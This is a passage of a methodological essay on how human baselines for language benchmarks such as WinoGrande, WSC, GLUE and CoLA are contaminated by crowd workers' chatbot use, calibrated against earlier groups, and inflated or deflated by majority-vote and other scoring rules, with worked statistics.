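Individual studies have found higher rates. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they hadn't typed themselves. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% on Prolific, but that was only four people out of 50. Participants in both studies had to write answers in their own words, which is probably the kind of task people are most tempted to hand over to a chatbot, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered everything the workers did.

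On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of a sample of 49 people. The sample was small, but sampling error could not bring that figure close to 8%.

Programs that take surveys with no person involved are a separate problem. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected automation in 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the automated respondents looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outside researchers use the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that nobody can verify the result.

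*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing AI detection tests on seven platforms. Only 2.4% of people failed when the researchers tested them in person. Some of the online failures may come from people who weren't paying attention, so 41% is best read as an upper limit for that platform. The two studies still don't agree, and it isn't clear which set of tests is better.

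In August 2026, TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported that the platform would close for good on 30 September. The closure removes the worst source of such answers, but it also means that nobody can repeat Bender's study or the SuperGLUE study with workers from the same platform.

### Catching them

Most methods for detecting AI use depend on typing. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted at least ten words from somewhere else, those who pasted text for every open question, and those who admitted to using AI. Asher and colleagues looked for answers that were too long for the number of keys pressed. Some programs try to recognise AI-written text, but survey answers are short and these programs are meant for long passages, as *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points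 out.

A Winograd answer is a single click, which leaves little to examine for signs of chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or some other restricted answer, but Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only free text. The threat of rejection is also a weak deterrent, because researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in that data, including all 60 that had been either approved or rejected in studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI.

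Speed is a doubtful sign of whether a worker used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their experience with written answers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. But the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for the others, perhaps because it takes time to copy a question into another window and bring the answer back.

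It may be better to add one or two open questions to a multiple-choice test to help detect workers who use AI. Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball. Of the suspected AI users, 80% called it a sphere or spherical, while most other people called it round or a circle. This check will work only until workers or the models learn to give the plainer answer.

### How a human score becomes partly a machine score

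Let *H* be the accuracy of people working alone, *M* the accuracy of the model they consult, and *a* the share of answers that come from the model. The study then measures

(1 − *a*)*H* + *aM*

Suppose people score 92% and the model scores 98%. If 1% of the crowd workers' answers come from the model, the measured human score is 92.1%, and if 9% do, it is 92.5%. Neither would change anyone's conclusion. If 84% do, as Xu and Malkin's result for Mechanical Turk might suggest, the score is 97.0%. The measured gap between people and the model then shrinks from six points to about one, because the human baseline is mostly measuring the model.

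The formula assumes that workers who use a model pass on its answers faithfully. Asher and colleagues' results fit that assumption, since suspected cheaters outscored others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But on a multiple-choice reading check used by Xu and Malkin, only 67% of flagged participants answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. On a Winograd test, workers who did this would lower the human score. So 84% is a guess at the worst case for *a*, and a contaminated baseline can be too high or too low.

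### How strict to be

The argument for strict screening is that careless answers don't show what people understand. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in quality between human participants from different kinds of platform mattered several times more than bots or AI help. Loose procedures can also produce absurd results. One often-cited study judged only 14 of its 529 Mechanical Turk participants to be valid, and *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* attributes this to the study's data collection methods. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and then inviting back only the people who gave good data. This could work well against AI use because a few workers do most of the cheating. The rate of AI use that Sehgal and colleagues found would have been 0.4%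 without the 21 heaviest users.

Every filter changes which people the human baseline represents. A pass mark on reading questions removes careless workers, but also weak readers and many non-native speakers. Requiring a long approval history excludes newcomers, who have to do a lot of badly paid work to build one.

Filters based on accuracy have also become less reliable since 2019, because a worker with a good chatbot will pass them. If 9% of applicants use a model that always passes and half of the others pass, AI users make up 16.5% of the people admitted. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) warns more generally that careful, coherent answers are no longer evidence that a person gave them.

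It therefore seems better to check that workers are human and paying attention than to screen them for right answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Celebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, but only 17% of AI agents did. Such a check excludes few honest participants, but it won't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the test answers. The GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines include only the workers who were admitted. Researchers who use a pass mark could also give the test to some of the rejected workers and publish both scores.

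## Checking a group of workers against earlier results and experts

Researchers use pass marks and attention checks to choose which workers to admit to a study. These checks don't show how the admitted group compares with other people, so researchers can also give the group questions that other people have already answered and compare the scores. This is called pool calibration, and the main example for Winograd tests comes from the WinoGrande team.

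### Three older tests

Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a human score of 94.0% on questions that nobody outside the project had answered. They also gave crowd workers three older tests, partly to support earlier findings and partly "to calibrate the quality of our crowd worker pool".

| Question set | Questions | Earlier human score | Re-test | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WSC | 273 | 92.1% (Bender) | 96.5% | +4.4 |
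| PDPs | 80 | 90.9% (Davis and colleagues) | 92.5% | +1.6 |
| DPR (test portion) | 564 | none | 95.2% | |

The workers seem to have passed this check, since they beat the earlier human score on both tests that had one. DPR had no earlier human score (Isaak's 91% came later), so the workers' 95.2% is a new baseline and can't be used to check them.

The WinoGrande team didn't re-test its workers on the other sets in the paper. It probably left out COPA and Winogender, a set that measures gender bias, because their format is different. KnowRef would have been a better choice. It consists of Winograd-style problems from Reddit, Wikipedia and subtitles, and its developers had already measured a human score of 92.0%. Its test set has 1,269 questions. The WinoGrande team paid workers three cents to check a question, so at that rate three answers to every KnowRef question would have cost about $114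 before fees.

### What a high score rules out

The results do show that most of the workers were reading the questions. Suppose that some of the answers on WSC were coin flips and all the others were right. Half of the coin flips would be wrong, so a score of 96.5% means that at most 7% of the answers were coin flips. If the score comes from majority votes of three workers, the limit rises to about 22%, because two attentive workers can outvote one who guesses.

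The WinoGrande workers may also be better at these questions than most people, in which case 94.0% overstates how well most people would do on WinoGrande. A re-test score 4.4 points above the earlier one is a reason to suspect this.

Practice is one possible reason. The team collected 77,000 questions and had three workers validate each of them, which makes about 231,000 judgements. A regular in this pool could have seen hundreds of Winograd-style questions before taking the old tests. It isn't clear how many did, because Sakaguchi and colleagues give neither the number of people who took the old tests nor the filters for choosing them. (The people who wrote the questions needed a 99% approval rate and 5,000 approved tasks.)

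Some workers may also have known the questions already. The schemas are on a public web page, *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, and Mechanical Turk workers on SuperGLUE saw one in their instructions the same year. Remembering an answer raises a worker's score on the old test but not on a new one. Bender's workers could have seen the schemas too, though they had four fewer years to do so.

### A score that doesn't fit 273 questions

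The 96.5% also doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 273, since 263 would give 96.3% and 264 would give 96.7%. RoBERTa's 90.1%, by contrast, corresponds to 246 right answers.

At least two explanations are possible. The workers may have answered all 285 sentences in the longer version of the collection, where 275 right answers make 96.5%. Or the score may be the share of all individual answers that were right. Three workers per question would give 819 answers to the 273 questions, and 790 right answers would also make 96.5%.

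Bender's 92.1% is an individual accuracy, and a majority vote usually scores higher than the people who cast it. The WinoGrande workers therefore did better than Bender's if the 96.5% is an average over single answers, but they may have been no better, or even slightly worse, if it comes from majority votes. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that they used the majority of three workers for the WinoGrande questions, but they don't give the rule for the older tests. They probably used the same one, though that is a guess.

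The PDP and DPR scores fit both rules, so they can't show which one was used. On the PDPs, for example, 92.5% could be 74 majority votes out of 80 or 222 single answers out of 240.

### How far chance can move a score on 80 questions

The difference on the PDPs is much smaller, and chance could easily explain it. A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have written, and another 80 would have been a little easier or harder. The usual 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* questions is

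*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 74 right answers out of 80 the margin is 5.8 points, which gives an interval from 86.7% to 98.3%.

This formula gives margins that are a bit too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on 80,000 simulated tests with between three and 100 questions. They studied language models' scores, but the arithmetic is the same for people. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero, however few questions there are.

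Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. The extra terms pull the interval towards 50% and keep it from going above 100%. For the PDPs it runs from 84.6% to 96.5%. The earlier 90.9% is well inside, as is nearly every other human score on a Winograd test.

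The 90.9% is also uncertain, because it comes from 19 people and 108 questions. Together, these uncertainties give the difference between the two PDP scores a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two equally good groups would differ by 1.6 points or more about two times in three. The true standard error is probably larger, because the 108 questions came from only 66 texts. Questions about the same text tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

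The two groups also answered different questions. Davis and colleagues planned to keep all but the 60 contest questions secret for later use, so at most 60 of the 80 public PDPs can have been among their 108 drafts. On the contest questions, the people in New York gave the intended answer 96.75% of the time. The way the organisers picked those questions raised that score, but if it were used as the earlier score, the WinoGrande workers would be about four points behind instead of 1.6 points ahead.

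Chance is less likely to explain the gap on WSC. The Wilson interval for 96.5% on 273 questions runs from 93.6% to 98.1%, which excludes Bender's 92.1%. Both groups also answered mostly the same questions, so an unusually hard question would have lowered both scores. The 4.4-point gap therefore probably reflects a real difference, either in the people or in how they were scored.

### A second group on the same schemas

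Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, put all 285 WSC sentences to Mechanical Turk workers. They followed the WinoGrande procedure as they understood it, with three workers per sentence and a majority vote. They set no qualification test but admitted only native English speakers in the US who had an approval rate above 99% and the platform's "master" status. They paid $0.12 per question, or roughly $28 an hour at about 15 seconds per question.

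The majority gave the keyed answer on 279 of the 285 sentences, or 97.9%, which is 5.8 points above Bender's score and 1.4 above the WinoGrande team's. This result suggests that a practice test isn't necessary for a very high score, although the other filters were strict.

Individually, these workers were much closer to Bender's. Abdou and colleagues report that all three workers agreed on 82.5% of the sentences, which is 235 of them. On the other 50, one worker disagreed with the other two. This is enough to work out individual accuracy to within about a point and a half:

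- If the six wrong majorities were all split votes, the workers gave 799 keyed answers out of 855, or 93.5%.
- If the six were all unanimous, they gave 787, or 92.0%.

Bender's 92.1% lies inside this range. The two groups also took about the same time per question, 15.3 and 15 seconds. So with the same scoring rule, the workers in 2020 look about as good as those in 2015, and the vote accounts for most or all of the 5.8 points. The same may well be true of the WinoGrande workers, but nobody can do the calculation without their agreement rate.

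### Small changes to the sentences

Abdou and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the sentences change in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They started from sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" and made seven kinds of changes by hand, keeping the answer key the same. For example, they put the sentence in the present tense, replaced Sid and Mark with Lucy and Emma, or added a relative clause. Some changes didn't work for every sentence, so the altered sets differ in size.

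| Change | Questions | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 285 | 97.9% |
| Tense | 281 | 96.8% |
| Synonyms or new names | 285 | 96.1% |
| Added adverb | 283 | 95.4% |
| Singular or plural | 253 | 94.5% |
| Active or passive | 220 | 92.3% |
| Gender | 155 | 92.3% |
| Added relative clause | 283 | 91.2% |

People scored 6.7 points lower when a relative clause was added to the sentences. Some of these sentences were clumsy. One begins "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris", and using "which" for a person probably lowered scores. But versions of a test often differ in this way. Human scores on two sets with the same problems and the same answer key can differ by more than the 4.4 points between Bender's and the WinoGrande team's results, so it is only safe to compare two groups of people if they answer identical questions.

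The table also gives weak evidence that workers weren't simply remembering the schemas. Swapping in new names and synonyms lowered scores by only 1.8 points, so people weren't relying much on the exact wording. The evidence is weak because anyone who knew the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase would probably recognise it with a cup and a backpack.

### Asking experts about the misses

A low score on altered sentences could mean that the workers made mistakes or that the changes had spoiled the questions. To find out which, Abdou and colleagues gave three linguistics graduate students 99 altered sentences that the crowd majority had answered incorrectly. The students tried to answer each one and could also mark it as too ambiguous, with the majority again deciding the result.

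They found ten of the 99 sentences ambiguous. On the remaining 89, they chose the keyed answer 67 times and the other answer 22 times. At first glance, about two thirds of the misses were the crowd's mistakes, and the other 32 suggest a problem with the question or the key.

The share of real mistakes may be lower than two thirds. If the students missed those 22 sentences because neither answer was clearly right, they probably also guessed right on about 22 others like them. The crowd would then have missed only 45 sentences that had a clear answer. The actual number is probably between 45 and 67, since the students could mark unclear sentences as ambiguous and presumably did so with some of them.

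The results also varied with the kind of change. The students gave the keyed answer on all ten of the unambiguous sentences with switched genders, so the crowd's score of 92.3% there fell short of 100% mostly because of workers' mistakes, not unclear sentences. On sentences with relative clauses, the students gave the keyed answer only 13 times out of 24, which is no better than guessing. Many of those sentences had probably become unclear, so the 91.2% in the table is a poor measure of how well people read.

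This kind of review is biased in the crowd's favor. The experts saw only questions that the crowd had missed, so any correction could only raise the human score. The crowd must also have matched the key on some questions by luck, or when the key was doubtful, but nobody looked for those. The altered sets contain 1,760 questions, of which the crowd got about 94.3% right. Dropping the 32 doubtful ones would raise this to 96.0%, but a fair review would have dropped some of the crowd's successes as well. Abdou and colleagues didn't send the six missed original sentences to the students, so the crowd's 97.9% score on the originals hasn't been checked this way.

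### Experts and crowd workers on grammar

Researchers can also compare crowd workers with experts directly. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), one of the tasks in GLUE, doesn't test common sense, but it has human scores for both groups. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles. The task is to say whether each sentence is acceptable English. For example, "They can sing" is acceptable and "many evidence was provided" isn't.

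About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so plain accuracy would flatter a program that accepts everything. CoLA therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of sentences marked acceptable in both the person's answers and the key, and *TN* is the number marked unacceptable in both. *FP* is the number marked acceptable only in the person's answers, and *FN* is the number marked acceptable only in the key. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for answers unrelated to the key. GLUE multiplies it by 100, so it is easy to mistake for a percentage.

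Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers, judge 200 sentences. The students' majority judgments scored 71.3, which corresponds to 87% accuracy. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman had five crowd workers judge each of 500 other sentences, and the workers' majority judgments scored 66.4. Nangia and Bowman attribute the 4.9-point gap to the linguists' expertise.

They may be right, but the evidence is thin. With 200 and 500 sentences, the difference has a standard error of roughly six points, so equally good groups would often differ by this much. The two groups also saw different sentences and had different tasks. The students judged whether sentences were acceptable, while the crowd workers judged whether the speaker was a native speaker of English. These tasks aren't quite the same, because native speakers sometimes say ungrammatical things and non-native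 speakers can be perfectly fluent.

Published figures for the experts' majority score differ. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) credits the human scores to Warstadt and colleagues and gives the same average for single experts, 69.7, but it puts their majority score at 76.1 instead of the original 71.3. The higher figure would double the gap between experts and crowd workers to 9.7 points, but the original fits the reported 87% accuracy better. Single experts' scores had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the choice of linguists matters almost as much as the choice between linguists and crowd workers.

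The expert score helps explain the crowd's score of 66.4. The experts fell 28.7 points short of 100, compared with the crowd's 33.6, so most of the crowd's shortfall must come from the sentences and the answer key rather than from careless workers. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that errors in scanning the source texts affect 1–2% of the sentences, and they attribute the remaining disagreement to missing context and differences of dialect.

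Nangia and Bowman could easily have run a better comparison by giving some of their workers the 200 sentences for which Warstadt and colleagues had published the students' judgements. They used the test set instead because they wanted to compare people with the systems on GLUE's leaderboard. That choice suited their purpose, but it meant that the workers and the students had no questions in common.

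### A procedure for calibrating a pool

These cases suggest a better way to run the check:

1. Choose an anchor set, which is a set of questions that an earlier group has answered and for which the answers to each question are available. Keep the wording, the answer options and the instructions exactly the same.
2. Mix the anchor questions with the new ones and give both to the same workers, so that practice and fatigue affect both equally.
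3. Score both groups by the same rule. Individual accuracy is the safest, because it doesn't depend on how many people answered each question.
4. Before collecting any answers, decide how large a difference would still count as equal.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference and compare it with that margin.
6. Have experts review the questions that the workers missed, along with a similar number that they got right, without telling the experts which are which.

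The margin in step 4 should depend on what the human score is for. If a contest requires machines to come within five points of people, a calibration that allows five points of error is too loose, and two or three would be more reasonable.

For step 5, the researchers calculate the difference between the two groups' shares of keyed answers on each of the *n* questions, always subtracting in the same order, and average the differences. The 95% interval is roughly that average plus or minus 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the groups are equal for practical purposes. If it lies completely outside, they aren't. If it lies partly inside and partly outside, the test was too small to tell. This outcome is common and doesn't show that the groups are the same.

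With three people per group answering each question and individual accuracy around 92%, *s* would be about 20 points. The interval would then extend 4.4 points either way on 80 questions and 2.4 points on 273. So the 80 PDPs could not have shown that two groups are within three points of each other, and the 273 WSC questions could have done so only if the groups' scores differed by no more than about half a point. With about 700 questions, the interval would shrink to 1.5 points either way, and the scores could differ by up to about 1.5 points. If a few workers answer most of the questions, the true uncertainty is larger, so it makes sense to limit how many each person can answer.

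An anchor set also has to be hard enough to reveal differences between the groups. If both score 99%, they may still differ a lot on harder questions. Old public questions are risky for the reasons above, so it would be better if test makers kept a few hundred questions private and shared them and the human answers with other researchers.

These checks work only if researchers publish the details of their human tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people, how the researchers recruited them and how the human test differed from the model's. It also asks for a reason if the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. Comparing a majority vote of three people with a single model would need such a reason. Few benchmark papers report nearly this much detail. *HumanVQA*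 (2026) reports an audit of 101 papers on benchmarks for models that work with images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

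## Combining several people's answers into one score

The scoring rule alone can change a human score by about nine points. The people in New York scored 90.9% on the PDPs. If Davis and colleagues had marked a question as correct whenever most of the 19 people chose the intended answer, the same answers would have scored 100%, because each question was answered correctly by at least 12 people.

### Four scoring rules

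Researchers who have several answers to each question mostly use one of these:

- Individual accuracy is the number of answers that match the key, divided by the number of all answers. It estimates how often one person from the group gets a question right.
- Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions on which more than half of a small group choose the keyed answer.
- Unanimous-subset accuracy leaves out every question on which the group disagreed. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the agreed answer matches the key.
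- Best-person accuracy is the highest individual score in the group.

Even individual accuracy depends on how the answers are averaged. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a test about social situations in videos, five people answered the same 300 questions and got 1,279 of 1,500 answers right, or 85.3%. Averaging the accuracy scores for the test's eight kinds of question instead gives 84.8%, because kinds with few questions then count as much as kinds with many.

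The average also depends on who is included. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models on whether "they" is singular or plural, notes that "mean human accuracy" can be defined in several ways. Two groups of crowd workers scored 68.5% and 69.0%, while local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%. An average over everyone would depend mostly on the proportion of students.

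### Why a vote usually scores higher

Suppose three people answer a question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Majority-vote accuracy is therefore

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each person is right 92.5% of the time, the vote is right 98.4% of the time. With five people it would be 99.6%.

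In practice, the gains from voting are smaller because people tend to miss the same questions. If everyone gets 90% of a test's questions right, but only a quarter of people get each remaining question right, individual accuracy is again 92.5%. A majority of three is right on only 16% of the hard questions, so the vote scores 91.6%, slightly less than a single person. Voting corrects mistakes that are scattered across different questions, but it lowers accuracy on any two-choice question that most people get wrong.

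*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) includes enough scores to compare the formula with real people's results. In this commonsense test, people choose the most likely of four endings to a description, such as what a woman does after she sits down at a piano. Five Mechanical Turk workers answered 100 questions.

| Group size | Actual score | Expected if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
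| 1 worker | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 3 workers | 85% | 92% |
| 5 workers | 88% | 96% |

With three workers, the vote gained about two points instead of the nine the formula predicts. With five workers, it gained about five points instead of 13. The paper's first author also answered the questions, as an "expert", and scored 85.0%, the same as a vote of three workers and less than a vote of five.

### Nine people on each schema half

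Davis and colleagues report how many people gave the intended answer to each question, so we can calculate how voting would have affected their results. Nine people answered each of two sets of 89 schema halves, here called set A and set B. The last column of the table gives the chance that the majority of three people drawn at random from the nine is right.

| People right, out of nine | Questions in set A | Questions in set B | Chance that a majority of three is right |
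| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 50 | 63 | 84/84 |
| 8 | 22 | 11 | 84/84 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 | 77/84 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 65/84 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 50/84 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 34/84 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 19/84 |

There are 84 ways to draw three people from nine. If seven of the nine got a question right, all three people are right in 35 of the draws, and exactly two are right in another 42 (21 pairs of people who were right, times two who were wrong). The majority is therefore right in 77 of the 84 draws, or 92%. If six of the nine got the question right, the counts are 20 and 45, so the majority is right in 65 draws, or 77%.

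The nine people per question gave 1,482 intended answers out of 1,602, so individual accuracy is 92.5%. Adding up the chances in the last column over all 178 questions gives an expected 171.7 correct majorities, or 96.5%. A particular draw would typically land within about a point of that. (The calculation treats an "X" for "ambiguous" as a wrong answer, as the published scores do.)

The same method works for the PDPs, where 19 people answered each question:

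| Scoring rule | PDPs | Set A | Set B | Sets A and B together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual accuracy | 90.9% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Majority of three | 96.1% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Majority of five | 98.1% | 98.7% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Majority of everyone | 100% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| Unanimous questions only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best person | 100% | 100% | 97% | not applicable |

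The rule for combining answers can change which set looks easier. Individuals did slightly better on set B, but a vote of three did better on set A. Mistakes on set A were scattered, with 22 questions that only one person missed, and a vote removes all of those mistakes. Set B had fewer mistakes in total, but more of them were on a few badly made questions, where a vote doesn't help.

As more people vote, the result depends less on how careful each one was. With a very large group, the score on two-choice questions approaches the share of questions on which most people in the population agree with the key. This makes it a poor measure of how well people perform, though a good one of the questions and the key.

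### How strongly mistakes go together

The formula for independent answers predicted 98.4% for a vote of three on the schemas, which is 1.9 points too high. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives a method for correlated decisions, in which two people's answers depend on whether a first person was right. If *a* is another person's chance of being right when the first is right, and *b* is that chance when the first is wrong, the vote's accuracy is

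*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*²

The three terms cover the cases where the first two people are right, where only the second is wrong, and where only the first is wrong.

The New York counts give both chances. When one person answered one half of a schema correctly, another person did too 93.5% of the time. When one person got it wrong, another was right only 80.8% of the time. A person was about three times as likely to miss a question that someone else had missed as one that the other person had got right. With these numbers the formula gives 97.0%, much closer to the actual 96.5%. The result is still too high because the formula assumes that the second and third person's mistakes are unrelated once the first person's answer is known. But a question that two people have missed is probably harder than one that a single person has missed.

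### What a vote could explain

On the New York schemas, switching from individual accuracy to a vote of three adds 4.0 points. Bender's 92.1% on WSC is 4.4 points below the WinoGrande team's 96.5%. Voting could therefore produce a gap of about that size even if both groups of workers were equally good.

This doesn't prove that it did. The New York questions and participants were different from those for WSC, and both calculations end at 96.5% by coincidence. It also isn't known whether the 96.5% comes from a vote. But a vote did have a similar effect on the answers that Abdou and colleagues collected for WSC.

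The result is the opposite on the PDPs. If the WinoGrande workers' 92.5% was a majority vote, it should be compared with the 96.1% scored by a vote of three New York participants, which would put the workers 3.6 points behind instead of 1.6 ahead. However, the questions were partly different, so one set may just have been harder.

Sakaguchi and colleagues did use a majority of three for the 94.0% on WinoGrande. If the workers' mistakes were independent, an individual accuracy of 85% would produce that score. Mistakes are rarely independent, so individual accuracy was probably higher. In New York, single people made about twice as many errors as a vote of three, and at that ratio single WinoGrande workers would score about 87%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that one person would do noticeably worse than the published baseline.

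The 100% human score on SuperGLUE-WSC comes from majority votes of five people, so it is also a poor guide to individual accuracy. If five people each answered 92.5% of questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on all 146 questions 58% of the time. Shared mistakes make a perfect score less likely, so the SuperGLUE workers were probably somewhat more accurate than 92.5%, but they could still have been far from perfect.

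### Questions on which everyone agreed

GLUE's human average of 87.1 comes from a vote among five workers on each question. When Nangia and Bowman counted only the questions on which all five agreed, the average rose to 93.7. The human score on WNLI, already high, rose from 95.9% to 97.5%.

Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether vague instructions had lowered the human scores. People may disagree on a question because the instructions gave no clear guidance or because the question is hard. To separate these causes, they looked at how the language model BERT scored on the same subset. BERT had learned the labelling conventions from large training sets, so vague instructions for people shouldn't have affected it, and its score should rise only if the removed questions were truly hard.

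BERT's average rose 3.0 points, from 80.5 to 83.5, while the human average rose 6.6 points. This widened the human lead from 6.6 to 10.2 points. Nangia and Bowman write that the lead grew by 3.1 points, but their published averages give 3.6. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT had been 4.6 points more accurate than people, but people were 1.3 points more accurate on the unanimous questions. Nangia and Bowman see this as support for the view that imprecise guidelines had lowered the human scores.

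The comparison with BERT is a good idea, but it probably overstates the effect of the guidelines. The filter selects questions by people's answers, so it removes many human mistakes directly but removes BERT's mistakes only when they fall on the same questions. On the New York schemas, where the instructions were simple, keeping only the 113 unanimous questions raises the human score from 92.5% to 100%. It would be fairer to select questions on which one group of workers agrees and then score different workers on them.

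On WNLI, the human lead grew by 7.4 points because people gained 1.6 points and BERT's score fell from 65.1% to 59.3%. BERT's 65.1% is exactly the score for always giving the more common answer, and no system on the leaderboard had done better. BERT's score therefore probably fell because that answer was less common in the subset, not because the questions were harder.

Five people can also agree on an answer that differs from the key. The two WNLI scores fit only two possible subsets, one of 118 questions with three human errors and one of 81 questions with two. In either case, all five workers chose the same answer, which differed from the key, on at least two questions.

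### The best person

A claim that a machine is better than any human requires a comparison with the best people. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson played against two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Declerck and colleagues contrast these matches with language tests, whose developers often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely.

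Using the best individual score isn't very useful for Winograd tests. The questions are supposed to be obvious, so somebody in a large enough group will nearly always score close to 100%. This happened even with the 19 people who took the PDPs.

Choosing the best person after the test rewards luck, just as removing low scorers does. If all nine people had a true accuracy of about 93%, the top score on set B would average around 96% or 97%, and the actual best score was 97%. That person also scored 99% on the PDPs, which is better evidence of real skill than the top score on set B. The person with 100% on set A scored 96% on the PDPs, and the one with 100% on the PDPs scored 98% on set A. Researchers who want a best-person score should therefore pick the person using one set of questions and report that person's score on another.

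The five people's scores in PsycheMME ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%. Five equally good people could easily differ by that much on 300 questions, so it isn't clear that any one of them was the best.

### Combined sets that aren't votes

In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) report scores for individuals alongside scores for combined sets of answers. They translated a test of implied meaning into Slovene and adapted it. In one question, a woman who lives in the city says of a holiday in a forest cabin that "it was so green", and the reader has to work out that she didn't much like it. Each volunteer received 50 random questions from a pool of 300, and 57 volunteers returned complete answers.

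In Brglez and Vintar's study, individual volunteers averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The researchers then assembled the answers into six complete sets, which averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each set drew on different volunteers but had only one answer per question, so there was no voting to change the average much.

The smaller spread is expected, because luck affects scores less on longer tests. Among people with an accuracy of 84%, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points on 50 questions and a little over 2 on 240 questions (the part of the test used for the sets). So the volunteers may have differed less in ability than their scores suggest.

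Brglez and Vintar had at least six answers to every question, so they could have taken a majority vote instead of scoring single answers. If people's mistakes were independent, a vote of three would have scored about 93%. SWAG suggests that the actual gain would have been much smaller, but even a few points would have changed the comparison with GPT-5, whose score of 81% with Slovene instructions Brglez and Vintar call practically on par with people. They averaged GPT-5's scores over three runs, so the comparison uses single answers for both people and GPT-5.

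### Ties, group sizes and unclear labels

A vote also needs a rule for ties, which can happen with an even number of people or more than two possible answers. Two answers tied on about 2% of the questions in one GLUE task, and Nangia and Bowman chose the one that was more common in the development set. *HumanVQA* counts ties as correct in its human consensus, which favors people.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) leaves ties out, so different groups are scored on different questions. The study also shows why votes by groups of different sizes aren't comparable. Senior and junior researchers sorted research pitches into four levels of quality. In the filtered panels, the senior majority was right on 39.7% of the untied pitches and the junior majority on 40.8%. But the junior panels were larger, and their score fell to 36.1% when the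 researchers randomly reduced them to the size of the senior panels.

Some papers make it hard to tell which rule they used. In *OmniSpatial* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, three people answered each question and the majority decided the final answer. The paper reports an "average accuracy" of about 89% for people and treats this as an upper bound on performance. The average may be over kinds of question, but a reader could easily take it for the score of a typical person. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used three workers but averaged their scores, which gave 95.6% on the original English questions. That figure describes how well one person does, unlike WinoGrande's 94.0%, which also comes from three people per question.

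### Scoring people against each other

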